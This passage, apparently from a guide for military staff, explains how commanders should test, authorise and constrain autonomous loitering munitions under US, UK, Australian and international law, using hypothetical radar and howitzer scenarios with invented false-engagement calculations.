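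The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers this waiver one of the directive's significant loopholes. The directive's separate requirements to test the weapon and review its legality still apply, so a unit that receives a weapon under a waiver should still ask for both reports. A unit also should not assume that a weapon has been through senior review just because the process exists. Human Rights Watch cites a department spokesperson who said in 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review.

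These rules may also change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon in June to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. On 23 September, after that deadline, Wood and Hamilton still described the two-stage senior review as current. Staff should check which version of the directive their weapon was approved under.

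### Britain and Australia

Britain regulates military AI as a whole through JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. Projects with significant legal or ethical risks go to a senior requirements committee or to ministers for approval, according to *The UK's AI Principles*. Each major defence organisation has also appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, the UK Defence Journal reports, so a British commander has a named official to ask about a system's history. But a minister who approves a project years ahead can't have considered the specific place and time in which a commander will use the system.

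Australia's Defence AI policy of March 2026 commits the armed forces to Article 36 reviews, values-based principles and "proportionate controls". An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, calls this the right policy but argues that published targeting doctrine hasn't yet turned it into a standard for training commanders. The article mostly concerns decision support and describes an officer who has ninety seconds to act on a partner nation's recommendation and has to invent a procedure. An officer with an autonomous weapon has more time before launch but would consult the same targeting doctrine.

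### Six facts on one page

Just Security's article sensibly argues that commanders don't need to write code, just as they don't need to know the physics of bombs, but that they do need to thoroughly understand a particular weapon's risks. Specialists can explain those risks, but they have to do it in a form that a brigade staff can use at night, under pressure. One page is probably enough. The table shows what that page might contain for the radar-hunting munition, with invented answers.

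| Subject | Too vague to use | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Target profile | "Enemy air-defence radars" | Signals of two named radar types, with a list of civilian radars that come close |
| Conditions tested | "Extensively tested" | Sixty flights over open desert in summer, none in mountains and none against decoys |
| Error rates | "95 percent accurate" | Missed radars and false engagements counted separately, each with the number of trials and the margin of uncertainty |
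| Known failure modes | "No significant faults" | Steep slopes can reflect a signal and lead the munition to the wrong spot |
| Lost communications | "Fails safe" | Searches for ten more minutes and can still attack, then crashes at a preset point |
| Software | "Latest version" | Version number and every change since the tests |

"95 percent accurate" could mean that the munition finds 95 percent of the radars, or that 95 percent of its strikes hit radars. A commander worried about a nearby school needs the second figure, but that figure changes with the number of look-alikes in the search area. "Fails safe" is also ambiguous. An engineer might consider it safe for a munition to finish its mission when the link drops, because it then won't fall unexploded into a field. The directive sets no general rule for a lost link.

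The page should also list conditions in which the munition has not been tested. If nobody has flown it in heavy rain and the page omits this, the staff may assume that it was tested and performed well.

### Why a test result doesn't travel

A test measures how a weapon performs against particular objects in particular surroundings. In the hypothetical desert trials, the only radars for miles were the ones the testers had put there. A valley with an airfield and a weather station contains other signals that the munition might mistake for its target, so false engagements could become more common even though the weapon hasn't changed.

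Seasons matter most for weapons that recognise objects by camera. Suppose engineers trained one on summer pictures of missile launchers. In January, snow hides the edges that the software relied on, and farmers have covered their machinery with tarpaulins. A covered harvester may then look more like the launchers in the training pictures than a real launcher does.

The enemy has a reason to behave in ways that make the test results wrong. Its crews may move radars next to houses, set out decoys, or change their habits after the first losses. Testers can imitate some of this, but they have to guess what a particular opponent will do. According to Just Security's article, no test programme can predict every outcome, especially against an adaptable opponent. American policy likewise requires a new senior review of a modified weapon if its intended environment, its targets or the expected countermeasures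 differ substantially from those that officials approved.

A local trial can close part of the gap. The unit could fly the munition without its warhead over friendly ground that resembles the valley, and record everything it would have attacked. A day or two of flights might reveal an airport radar that it would attack, or a ridge that blocks the abort order. The crew could also cut the link to see whether the munition does what the manual describes.

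A local trial of twenty flights will probably miss a fault that occurs once in several hundred, and a trial over friendly ground doesn't show how the weapon behaves when an enemy is present. Such a trial is therefore much better for finding reasons to restrict a weapon than for finding reasons to trust it further. If the munition locks on to the airport radar even once, the commander has enough reason to exclude the airport, but twenty flights without trouble don't justify doubling the search time or extend an approval to surroundings that the senior officials never considered.

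### When the software changes

Modifications can quickly make a munition effectively a different weapon. The American directive requires further testing when a weapon is changed after its initial operational tests, to make sure that critical safety features haven't degraded. It requires a new senior review only if the changes, including those to the algorithms, take the weapon outside its earlier approval.

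Making the font on the operator's screen clearer does not require an under secretary's approval, while adding a third radar type to the target profile might. Retraining is harder to judge, because the weapon's mistakes can change even if its list of targets stays the same. Wood and Hamilton point out that even small changes to the training data can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret. A Pentagon working group advises on whether a system needs senior approval, but it takes such questions from the armed services, special operations command and the defence agencies, so a brigade commander with doubts depends on one of them to ask.

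The directive also sets no procedure for telling units about a change, though it requires the services to monitor changes and keep training up to date. Australia hasn't published a rule for when an update to decision support software triggers a new legal review, and The Cove's article recommends one. The article also suggests that units flag any recommendation from a recently updated model. The flag wouldn't stop the strike, but it would require fuller records and could prompt a later review.

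A flag should carry more weight for an autonomous weapon, because nobody will examine the individual target before the strike. A cautious unit would not use a munition with new software until it had a note explaining what the engineers changed, which tests they repeated and whether the old limits on use still apply. It would also record the software version in each munition, because weapons delivered a month apart may look identical but behave differently.

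Wood and Hamilton argue that armed forces don't have enough time for all this. In Ukraine, software and tactics can change within days. Retraining a model on recent battlefield data can improve it, but testing the result may take longer than the manufacturer needs to produce the next version. Delay can also endanger civilians. A munition running last year's software may attack a decoy beside a house because its users are still waiting for the version that would ignore it.

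Wood and Hamilton would keep the reviews but place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review runs alongside development and catches defects before engineers build on them. This would probably find some faults sooner, but the companies would decide when to consult the advisers, so a firm in a hurry could leave them out. Someone would still have to test the finished version that soldiers load, and tell the unit what the tests found.

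Updates are likely to become more frequent. Under the June memorandum, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and Pentagon guidance on AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026).

### What each person has to be able to do

A commander who understands the one-page summary should be able to explain it without notes and name the limits that follow from it. For example, if the munition has never flown in mountains, the commander should see at once that searching the valley requires a local trial, tighter limits or a different weapon.

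The legal adviser has to know enough about the weapon to notice when an answer is evasive. The Cove's article includes a script of five questions for AI-derived targets, which adapts well to autonomous weapons. Two of the questions are whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI, and whether Australian rules of engagement authorise the strike, regardless of the standard a partner's tool reflects. The last is "If you had ten more seconds, what would you ask before authorisation?" With a searching munition, the adviser has to ask such questions before launch, about everything the munition might strike.

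Intelligence staff usually study objects that they hope to hit. For an autonomous weapon, they must also search the area for other things that resemble the target profile, and set a time after which nobody should rely on each finding. That may be months away for a list of civilian radars, but less than an hour for a photograph of an empty schoolyard.

According to Just Security, operators guide the weapon, observe it and end its engagements. They need to recognise from the display when it is departing from the plan, and to stop it without waiting for someone to confirm what is already clear. Fatigue and automation bias make both harder, so a unit needs enough trained operators to relieve one another.

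American policy requires the services to certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment. It also requires training that ensures commanders understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations, including the effects of enemy action, but it doesn't require the services to certify commanders. This seems backwards if, as Just Security's article argues, operators have in some ways the least control of anyone involved. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), a British advisory panel was more demanding of commanders and thought those who deploy AI-enabled systems would need a deeper understanding than a basic training package provides.

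Much of the training announced in 2026 is still being built, so a unit that deploys this winter will have to do much of its training itself. The June memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop and implement an AI curriculum that covers the technology's limitations. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, a Pentagon memo of 30 November set 4 December as the date for directing the services on robotics career fields, as part of a planned Autonomous Warfare Command due to begin operating by October 2027. In Australia, The Cove's article proposes a staff college module on AI-derived targeting but warns that training changes even more slowly than doctrine.

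Preparation could start with a test of understanding. Before each trial flight, the commander, the staff and the operators separately write down what they expect the munition to attack, what they expect it to ignore and what they expect it to do when the crew cuts the link. They then fly it and compare their predictions with what happened. People who are repeatedly surprised don't yet understand the weapon, however well they did in the classroom.

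A larger exercise could re-create the schoolyard case. An hour after launch, the exercise controllers tow a radar next to a shelter and send the drone away on another task. They then watch whether anyone notices that the dawn photographs are out of date, who believes they have the authority to abort, and how long the abort order takes to reach the munition. In another run, the staff might receive a software note the evening before the attack, with a change to the target profile in its fourth paragraph. In some exercises, the right decision should be not to launch, so that officers don't learn to launch every time.

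Units also need to keep practising the alternatives to autonomous weapons, because a brigade that has forgotten how to find and strike radars with a drone crew will find it very hard to decide against using the munition. The Senate's draft act would have the Pentagon study how the use of AI affects essential military skills.

### Grounds for refusing the weapon

A unit's unreadiness usually shows in ordinary conversation. Some signs are:

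- Two officers give different answers about what the munition does when it loses contact.
- Nobody knows which software version is in the crates, or who would tell the unit about a change.
- The legal adviser has seen the conclusion of the legal review but not its conditions.
- The intelligence staff can list the enemy's radars but not the civilian ones.
- Only one operator has ever practised an abort.

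Staff can fix most of these problems in a few days with some phone calls and another exercise. The commander should postpone using the weapon until they have.

Other problems are grounds for refusal. A commander who can't find out what the weapon might strike in a given place can't verify targets as Article 57 requires. Using a weapon outside its testing or approval breaches American policy, as does using one that has had no legal review. A munition should not be used near civilians if its behaviour after a lost link is unknown. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the UN expert group affirmed in an earlier report that a weapon that can't comply with international law must not be deployed.

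If the commander refuses to use the munition, the radars stay in the valley and the next aircrew may die because of them. That risk can justify using a munition that is likely to miss half its targets, but it is a poor reason to use one whose false engagements nobody has measured, because the commander then has no estimate of civilian harm to weigh against the lives of the crew.

The commander may not have to refuse outright. The munition might be acceptable on the bare ridges, or in a mode where an operator approves each target, until the unit can hold a local trial. A superior may still press for the full mission. A writer in The Cove who describes having "been in the room" for such decisions reminds officers, "You can say no." A commander who refuses should put the reasons in writing and send them up the chain, since the same munition may already be going to another brigade.

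## Setting objectives, authority and permitted targets

Once a unit understands how its weapon works, the commander has to decide what to use it for. Suppose enemy artillery in the farmland east of a town is shelling the houses and the only road out, and several thousand residents are waiting to leave. The division orders a brigade to stop the artillery firing on the town. The brigade has loitering munitions that can search the farmland by themselves and recognise vehicles by camera. The staff can't load the division's order into a munition, so they first have to turn it into a description of objects that the munition can recognise.

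### From intent to target profile

Ekelhof writes that objectives should be clear, concise, measurable and attainable. The brigade commander might therefore restate the order as "no shells on the town or the road until Friday evening, so that the residents can leave". Intelligence staff then work out what the shelling depends on: the guns, the small drones that spot for them, a command post, and the ammunition lorries. Jamming the spotter drones might be enough to protect the road. If the commander decides to destroy the guns instead, the staff narrow the order further, and each step leaves something out.

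| Step | What the staff settle | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | No shells on the town or the road until Friday evening | The division's wider plan |
| Way of stopping the shelling | Destroy the guns | Jamming, smoke, cutting off the ammunition |
| Target category | Self-propelled howitzers, which are guns on tracked, armoured vehicles | Mortars and towed guns that may also be firing |
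| Target profile | Tracks, a turret, a long barrel, a warm engine | Whether a particular howitzer is firing on the town |
| Match threshold | How closely an object must fit before the munition strikes | Anything odd about the scene that a person might notice |

The munitions could work perfectly without achieving the commander's objective. They might destroy six howitzers while mortars keep shelling the road. They might also strike a howitzer an hour after the enemy has agreed to let the residents leave, because it would still match the target profile during a truce. Ekelhof quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that staff absorbed in the daily routine can slip into "blind target servicing", striking one target after another without regard to strategy. A munition that carries only a target profile always operates this way because it can't take strategy into account.

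Cherry and Johnson (2020), in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compare the programmed limits of an autonomous system with the orders a Marine commander gives a platoon. But they also quote the American definition of commander's intent, a statement of purpose that helps subordinates succeed "even when the operation does not unfold as planned". Marines who found the howitzers abandoned would report it and look for the mortars, while the munitions would probably strike the empty guns. The brigade's munitions would also fall well short of a 2018 British definition quoted in the paper, under which an autonomous system can understand "higher-level intent and direction".

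The staff therefore have to keep track of the purpose themselves. They could assign one officer to ask before each launch whether destroying another howitzer would still help the residents leave.

### What a match establishes

Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the law permits an attack on such an object, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one to which those judgments apply. With a searching munition, the staff can settle the legal question in advance only for a category of object. As Sari points out, staff can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object in front of a sensor is a launcher or a lorry.

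Sari uses two Israeli weapons to show that the difficulty of the remaining work depends on the profile. The Harpy compares radar emissions with a library of hostile signals. The emission defines the category of target, so a match applies the staff's legal judgment almost directly. The manufacturer says the Harpy aborts its attack if the radar stops transmitting. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb, uses learned images of a target type. A pilot normally assigns a target to each bomb, but Sari considers how such a weapon might search an area for several kinds of vehicle, rank what it finds and choose among them. Its learned features would only be proxies for the legally relevant facts.

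The brigade's munitions have the same weakness. Tracks and a long barrel usually indicate a howitzer, but an excavator also has tracks, and its long arm can resemble a barrel. The staff should ask whether each feature in a profile makes an object a military target or is merely common among military targets.

Sari concludes that, at launch, nobody can complete the duty to verify, because nobody can classify an object the weapon hasn't found yet. As Sari describes it, the ICRC holds instead that machines may not make legal determinations, so the person who activates the weapon must judge beforehand whether every strike it could make would be lawful. Sari replies that if only people may classify the target, and they can't do so before the weapon finds it, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which the ICRC doesn't claim.

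This is a strong objection to the ICRC's general principle, but it matters less in a narrow attack. If fresh imagery shows that the only tracked vehicles in the search area are enemy howitzers, the staff's judgment about the category holds for whichever one the munition finds. But the staff do need to know which objects are actually there. In the *Dragomir Milošević* case, which Sari cites, appeal judges at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia refused to accept that the character of a zone made attacks there lawful. Likewise, a judgment that everything east of the river is hostile would not be enough to justify attacks on the farmland.

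Proportionality is harder, because the expected harm depends on where the munition finds the howitzer it attacks. Sari sees three ways to deal with this. The munition could send its picture to a person, which slows the attack. Software could assess the harm, which current systems can't do competently. Or the munition could break off whenever it detects civilians or civilian objects at risk, which in Sari's view would severely limit its usefulness. That limit may be acceptable in inhabited farmland, but breaking off protects only the people the sensor can detect, and not, for example, a family in a cellar whom a camera can't see.

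### Who may activate the weapon

A three-part series in the journal *International Law Studies* examines human judgment across the life cycle of an autonomous weapon, from developers to commanders to operators. Its article on commanders, as the author summarises it for Just Security, describes them as the link between design and use, and argues that debates about human control often overlook them. Commanders decide whether to deploy the weapon and under what conditions. They prepare the unit through testing and training, and use mission planning and rules of engagement to confine the weapon to a defined area, certain categories of military objective or a limited period. They also oversee maintenance, monitoring and software updates and, if necessary, legal reviews of a substantially altered weapon.

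Testing can't remove all uncertainty, so commanders also have to weigh what remains against the needs of the operation. The article mainly argues that their early decisions can have more effect than a last-minute intervention by an operator, who may be too slow to keep up with the machine. The series therefore recommends that states specify who exercises judgment, when and where, instead of offering general assurances of human control.

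This is convincing for the farmland. Excluding a quarry full of excavators before launch protects their drivers more reliably than leaving the decision to an operator with two seconds to react. But planners can't exclude a danger that arises after they have finished. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) raise a similar objection to the Dutch approach, which places control in the planning stage and which they consider of little help in dynamic targeting. They also argue that any single formula for all weapons and uses will be either too loose or too strict, which is a good reason for rules of engagement to treat a radar in a desert differently from a howitzer beside a village.

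A searching munition has to be approved before it finds anything, so the person who activates it needs authority over every type of target in the profile and every part of the search area. For example, if the division has reserved decisions about command posts, the brigade can't include command posts in the profile.

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) proposes that a staff meets the Pentagon directive's requirement for "appropriate" human judgment if it is trained and certified on the weapon and has planned a lawful attack through the normal process. He builds on principles for the responsible use of autonomous weapons that Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, proposed in a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS (2021). Work considers the requirement met when the use of the weapon follows directly from a deliberate human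 decision to carry out a lawful attack.

A definite test is easier to train for than the word "appropriate". But the commander in the schoolyard case could have passed it with a certified staff, since the plan looked lawful at dawn. Passing shows that the unit prepared properly, but the rules must also cover what happens if the plan stops being sound.

Deveraux warns against reserving release authority for the secretary or the most senior commanders, because that would turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon that units could seldom use. He would let that authority vary by theatre and weapon, as it does for long-range missiles and scatterable mines. A division or joint task force might control the most controversial systems, which operate deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or even a battalion could release less controversial ones.

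Depth is only a rough guide to danger, since a short flight over the edge of a town can threaten more civilians than a long one over desert. A battalion may also have no lawyer and few intelligence staff. A better rule would give authority to the lowest level of command that has the information and staff to check what else in the area might match the target profile.

Rules of engagement should also state whether a match by the munition counts as positive identification. Sari shows that national standards of certainty differ. Norway requires that a target be more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires a good-faith belief based on more than speculation.

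Suppose the search area contains 6 howitzers and 60 tracked farm and building machines. The munitions' software correctly matches 90 percent of howitzers and wrongly matches 5 percent of the other machines. If it examines each object once, it will produce on average 5.4 correct matches (6 × 0.9) and 3 false ones (60 × 0.05). Only about 64 percent of its matches will be howitzers, which is well short of reasonable certainty. With 6 machines in the area instead of 60, the same software would reach about 95 percent. A rule that sets a match threshold is therefore incomplete unless it also limits the number of look-alikes in the search area.

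Delegated authority needs conditions under which it returns upward. For the brigade, these might include:

- Someone wants to add a target type or use a new software version.
- The search area would take in a village or an object on the no-strike list.
- Intelligence staff report that residents are moving through the farmland.
- A munition has struck something the commander did not intend.
- Truce talks begin, or the operation enters a new phase.

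If the brigade then can't reach the division, it should treat the authority as suspended, not as its own to use.

### Which objects to allow

Howitzers are military objectives by nature. A barn may become one through its use as an ammunition store, a bridge through its location on the enemy's supply route, and an empty hotel through its purpose, if the enemy plans to make it a headquarters. A system can recognise a howitzer from camera images, but a barn holding ammunition may look like any other barn.

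The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) warns of a trend towards loosening the limits on where forces use autonomous weapons and against what. The ICRC wants states to limit targets to objects that are military by nature, because the status of other objects can change quickly. A barn holding enemy supplies, for example, may become a civilian object again if the enemy empties it overnight. The UN expert group left this limit out of its text.

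The main objection to such a limit is that it rules out lawful and useful attacks. Deveraux accepts that allowing only easily distinguished targets, such as air defences and tracked vehicles, would meet the most pressing international concerns, but he thinks it would make the weapons less useful. He would rather forbid particular uses and let commanders judge the rest. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) likewise argues that the principle of distinction limits when, where and how forces may use autonomous weapons, but can't support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. A 2018 American working paper, which Deveraux cites, describes an autonomous system confined to an enemy headquarters complex. If that headquarters were in an office park, the buildings would be military targets only because of how they were used, and the ICRC's limit would rule out the attack.

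The limit is less restrictive than it first appears, because it would apply only to autonomous weapons. The barn, the bridge and the office park do not move, so a person can still select them and the brigade can strike them with a guided shell. The limit would hamper the brigade most when jamming prevents a person from picking out moving vehicles that look civilian, such as ammunition lorries. This would be a serious handicap against an enemy that fights mainly from pickup trucks. But those are also the vehicles that software is most likely to confuse with civilian ones. Deveraux himself suggests that policy could forbid autonomous attacks on people and on wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones.

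A brigade could therefore limit its default targets to objects that are military by nature and require the division's approval, place by place, for anything else. The staff would still have to watch for exceptions. An armoured ambulance may have the same hull as a troop carrier, and both armies may use the same model of howitzer.

People are the hardest targets to describe in a profile. Deveraux sees no technological reason why a machine couldn't recognise typical signs of a fighter, such as a weapon, an enemy uniform and a position in enemy territory. He also quotes the philosopher Leonard Kahn, who argues that "there is no algorithm for determining whether someone is a combatant". A farmer may carry a rifle, and a soldier in uniform may be wounded or trying to surrender. The philosopher Robert Sparrow grants that failure to recognise surrender wouldn't rule out autonomous weapons in roles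 where surrender seldom arises. His point supports using them against radars and missiles more than against infantry.

The ICRC adds that weapons built to find people could spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. A commander can't prevent that, but when the signs in Deveraux's list can't distinguish a fighter from someone who has just surrendered, that is reason enough to keep people out of the target profile. The brigade's attack on howitzers may still kill their crews, but the munitions would not be searching for people.

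### No-strike lists and proposals from software

A no-strike list consists mostly of named places, such as a clinic at a given address. A munition that recognises howitzers may be unable to recognise a clinic, so the staff have to convert each entry into an area that the munition must not attack. The area must be large enough to protect the clinic from a strike on a howitzer parked outside. If the restricted list permits attacks on a site only at night, the munition must be able to apply that condition, or the staff must exclude the site.

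No-strike lists change during an operation, and a munition launched at noon may still carry the morning's version. They also omit places that nobody has reported yet, such as a packing shed where families took shelter the night before. Someone has to check recent reports as well as the list.

Decision support systems can also introduce mistakes into the target profile. Suppose software that analyses drone footage reports "probable artillery" in a new part of the farmland and recommends adding a type of lorry to the profile because it often detects that lorry near the guns. If adding the lorry is a mistake, every munition that carries the profile will contain it. In an ordinary strike, an analyst would check one proposed target, and a mistake would usually affect one place.

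Before either proposal shapes the attack, the staff should be able to answer these questions:

- **Original evidence:** What did the sensor record, how old is the recording, and has an analyst looked at it?
- **Independent support:** Does a different kind of source agree, or do two databases contain the same intercepted call?
- **Legal status:** Is the lorry itself military, or does it merely appear near guns, as ambulances also do?
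- **Matching categories:** Does "artillery" in the software mean the same as in the munition's profile, or does it include mortars and rocket launchers?
- **Look-alikes:** What else in the new area could the munition mistake for a howitzer?

Software can help with some of this by comparing sources, but Sari notes that judging the credibility of a report is difficult to automate. He cites the Danish military manual's preference for several independent types of information. Under both the Danish and Norwegian manuals, putting a target on an approved list doesn't complete the duty to verify it. An example in the British manual is a headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation has moved elsewhere. An outdated list entry can therefore mislead both software and staff.

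If the staff can't answer the questions in time, they can still use the proposal to decide where to send a reconnaissance drone, but they should not use it to choose where to send a munition that will strike on its own.

### Choosing the means

Staff match weapons to targets in NATO's third phase, and an autonomous munition should have to compete with the alternatives. For one howitzer in the farmland, the comparison might look like this:

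| Question | Crewed aircraft | Remotely piloted drone | Autonomous munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the howitzer? | The aircrew or a controller on the ground | A distant crew watching video | Software using the profile |
| What if jamming cuts the link? | The aircrew can still see and decide | The crew may lose the picture and the shot | The search can continue |
| What if a family approaches? | The aircrew can hold fire if they notice | The crew can hold fire if they notice | The munition strikes unless it detects them or someone aborts |
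| Who on the commander's side is exposed? | The aircrew | Nobody aboard | Nobody aboard |
| How many areas can it search at once? | Few | Usually one per crew | One per munition |

People in an aircraft or at a screen also make mistakes, and the crew of a fast jet sees a target only briefly, but they can notice things that a target profile leaves out. The autonomous munition has the advantage when jamming or air defences keep people from seeing the target, when the target moves before a crew can reach it, or when the force has to search many places at once. Deveraux suggests that orders should name the conditions that justify using the munition, such as poor communications, a lack of air support or an emergency. An emergency can justify accepting more risk, but the munition will not recognise a howitzer any more reliably.

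Earlier American weapons show how much the size of the search matters. In the 1980s the US Navy built a version of the Tomahawk missile that flew beyond the horizon and searched a wide area for enemy ships. The navy never fired it at an enemy. The Pentagon later developed the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small weapon that passed its tests but never entered service. According to Work, officials feared that it would hit the wrong targets, especially as the search grew larger or longer.

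The Sense and Destroy Armor artillery shell was used in combat in Iraq in 2003. Each shell released two submunitions that scanned a circle about 150 metres across and fired down at any vehicle they detected. Deveraux reports that the shells destroyed nearly 50 vehicles. Gunners aimed them at places where they expected enemy armour, and the submunitions could attack only vehicles within that circle. If a reconnaissance drone finds the brigade's howitzers grouped in a field, firing this kind of shell at them would leave far less of the target selection to software than sending munitions to search the whole farmland.

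Cost also used to discourage wide searches, because commanders hesitated to fire an expensive missile without knowing that a target was there. Deveraux expects cheap drones to remove that restraint. A low price is a poor reason to choose an autonomous munition, because a cheaper weapon is no less dangerous to civilians and is easier to launch in greater numbers.

The munition is the wrong choice when the staff know where the howitzer is and can hit it with a guided shell, or when a drone crew has a working link and enough time. It is also wrong when the target is military only because of how the enemy is using it that day, or when the area contains many objects that resemble the target. It is a poor choice when success depends on knowing when to stop, as when the commander wants to frighten the gun crews into withdrawing without destroying every gun.

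The brigade can use different means in different parts of the farmland. Deveraux describes a headquarters that watches some areas with its own sensors and strike aircraft and leaves others to autonomous weapons. Here, drone crews could cover the fields near the village, where their radio link works and tractors are common. The munitions could search the bare ridge farther east, where jamming blocks the drones and the latest imagery shows no tracked vehicles except howitzers.

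## Writing the limits into the attack order

The howitzers move overnight from the ridge to a district of farms and gravel pits, and by morning they are shelling the road out of town again. Jamming keeps the brigade's drones away. Reconnaissance aircraft can photograph the district from a distance, but the guns move before shells can hit them. The commander decides to use loitering munitions, of which the brigade has twelve, and the staff have to write the order.

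Unlike an order for ordinary artillery, which names a target, an order for these munitions can only set operating limits within which they will find targets by themselves. The ICRC regards each engagement by such a weapon as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, so at launch the commander has to judge every strike that could follow. The ICRC considers this feasible only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small. The ICRC (2022) recommends limits on duration, area and scale partly to "enable human judgement and control in relation to a specific attack".

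### What each limit controls

The search area determines which objects the munitions can come across. The staff should draw it around places where they have evidence of howitzers and have counted the look-alikes. The boundary and any exclusion zone inside it each need a margin, because strikes scatter fragments and jamming can cause errors in a munition's estimate of its position.

The length of the search determines how old the staff's information can become and how much traffic can arrive. The staff have to specify when the time limit starts. If a munition takes 25 minutes to reach the district, a one-hour search that starts on arrival ends 85 minutes after launch. By then, a photograph taken half an hour before launch is almost two hours old.

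A limit on the number of engagements caps the damage from errors by the munitions or the staff. Each of these munitions can strike only once, so the commander sets the limit by deciding how many to launch. A gun that can fire repeatedly needs an explicit limit. Launching the munitions in small groups lets the staff check the first results before sending more. Further strikes may also become less necessary. The ICRC points out that the advantage of destroying identical objects varies with the wider military situation. For example, destroying a seventh howitzer matters less if the enemy has stopped firing.

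Stopping conditions are events that end the search early. A munition can check some of them itself, such as the time, its position or the number of tracked vehicles it has detected. Other conditions, such as a truce or residents setting out across the fields, will be known only to people. For each of those, the order has to name who watches for it and who sends the abort signal over whatever link the munition has.

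The munition also needs an instruction for when that link fails. It could stop at once, search for a few more minutes, or carry on to the end. Stopping at once is safest for civilians but lets the enemy defeat the attack with a jammer. If the munition carries on, any stopping condition that depends on a person no longer works. In a jammed district the link will often fail, so the staff should assess the attack as if nobody could recall the munitions.

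The authorisation needs an expiry time, after which the unit may no longer launch a munition. This is separate from duration, which limits how long a munition may search once launched. Suppose the commander approves the attack at nine o'clock and high winds delay the launch until one. Without an expiry time, the crew could launch on a four-hour-old judgment and still comply with a one-hour search limit.

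These limits are of little use if the munition can change them. Under the December 2025 draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS, states should ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters, including through machine learning during the mission, without human intervention.

In a United Nations transcript from September 2026, Türkiye says it reads paragraph 36D of the newer text as allowing autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person has already authorised. Commanders can apply this reading. A munition may choose its own way round a hill or dodge gunfire, but if this takes it outside the search area, it must not strike there.

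### Twelve munitions and eight howitzers

A calculation with invented figures shows how much the limits matter. Suppose the district contains 8 howitzers and 40 look-alikes, and the twelve munitions together examine each object once. In tests, the munitions struck 90 percent of howitzers and 2 percent of look-alikes.

On average, the attack would produce 7.2 correct engagements (8 × 0.9) and 0.8 false ones (40 × 0.02). Each look-alike has a 98 percent chance of escaping, so the chance that all 40 escape is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 percent. That leaves a 55 percent chance of at least one false engagement.

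Weapons often do worse in the field than in tests, so the staff repeat the calculation with a false-engagement rate of 6 percent. They also run it for only the northern part of the district, where they have counted 6 howitzers and 10 look-alikes.

| Search area | Share of look-alikes struck | Expected correct engagements | Expected false engagements | Chance of at least one false engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
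| Whole district | 2% | 7.2 | 0.8 | 55% |
| Whole district | 6% | 7.2 | 2.4 | 92% |
| Northern part | 2% | 5.4 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Northern part | 6% | 5.4 | 0.6 | 46% |

Even at the tripled error rate, the staff can expect fewer false engagements in the northern part (0.6) than in the whole district at the test rate (0.8), because the smaller area removes three quarters of the look-alikes. This is useful because the staff choose the area but can't know the error rate in the field beforehand. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* likewise argues that controlling a weapon's surroundings makes its behaviour more predictable.

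The table also shows that including the rest of the district adds 1.8 correct engagements. At the test rate, it adds 0.6 false engagements, or one for every three extra howitzers struck. At the higher rate, it adds 1.8 false engagements, so the brigade would strike one civilian machine for every extra howitzer.

The improvement comes from removing look-alikes, so cutting out empty fields would change nothing. The brigade could keep the larger area if it could get farmers to move their machines out first. Similarly, the ICRC notes that armed forces already put up barriers to keep civilians out of areas where autonomous weapons are active.

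Sending fewer munitions reduces the total damage they can do, but each strike is about as likely as before to be wrong. If the brigade sent only six over the whole district, and they came across objects in random order, they would make about 5.4 correct engagements and 0.5 false ones at the test rate. That is the same number of howitzers as in the northern part, with more than twice as many mistakes.

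### When the assumptions fail

The percentages in the last column assume that errors are independent, but real errors tend to cluster. If the gravel pits use twelve excavators of one model, and low sun makes one of them resemble a howitzer, the other eleven probably resemble howitzers too. The average number of false engagements could still be 0.8, but more attacks would have none and a few would have many. A limit on the number of munitions and a pause after the first few strikes are most valuable against that kind of failure.

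The calculation also assumes that the staff know the counts. If drivers bring another 20 machines out of barns during the search, the district has 60 look-alikes, and the chance of at least one false engagement at the test rate rises from 55 to 70 percent.

A circling munition may also examine the same object several times. Three independent looks at one excavator, each with a 2 percent chance of error, give a 5.9 percent chance of at least one error, which is almost the higher rate in the table. The staff should therefore ask the testers whether the 2 percent rate applies to each look or to each object over a whole flight.

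A longer search also gives more traffic time to arrive. Suppose five more look-alikes drive into the northern part every hour, and the munitions examine each of them once. A one-hour search then covers 15 look-alikes and a four-hour search covers 30.

| Duration | Expected false engagements at 2% | Chance of at least one | Expected false engagements at 6% | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
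| One hour | 0.3 | 26% | 0.9 | 60% |
| Four hours | 0.6 | 45% | 1.8 | 84% |

If the munitions examine all six howitzers in the first hour, the three extra hours double the expected false engagements and add no correct ones. The longer search makes sense only if more guns are likely to appear, for instance because their crews hide them in barns between firings. Even then, four one-hour searches are better than one four-hour search. The munitions encounter much the same traffic, but the staff can look at new photographs before each launch and decide to cancel it.

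### Why no percentage settles the matter

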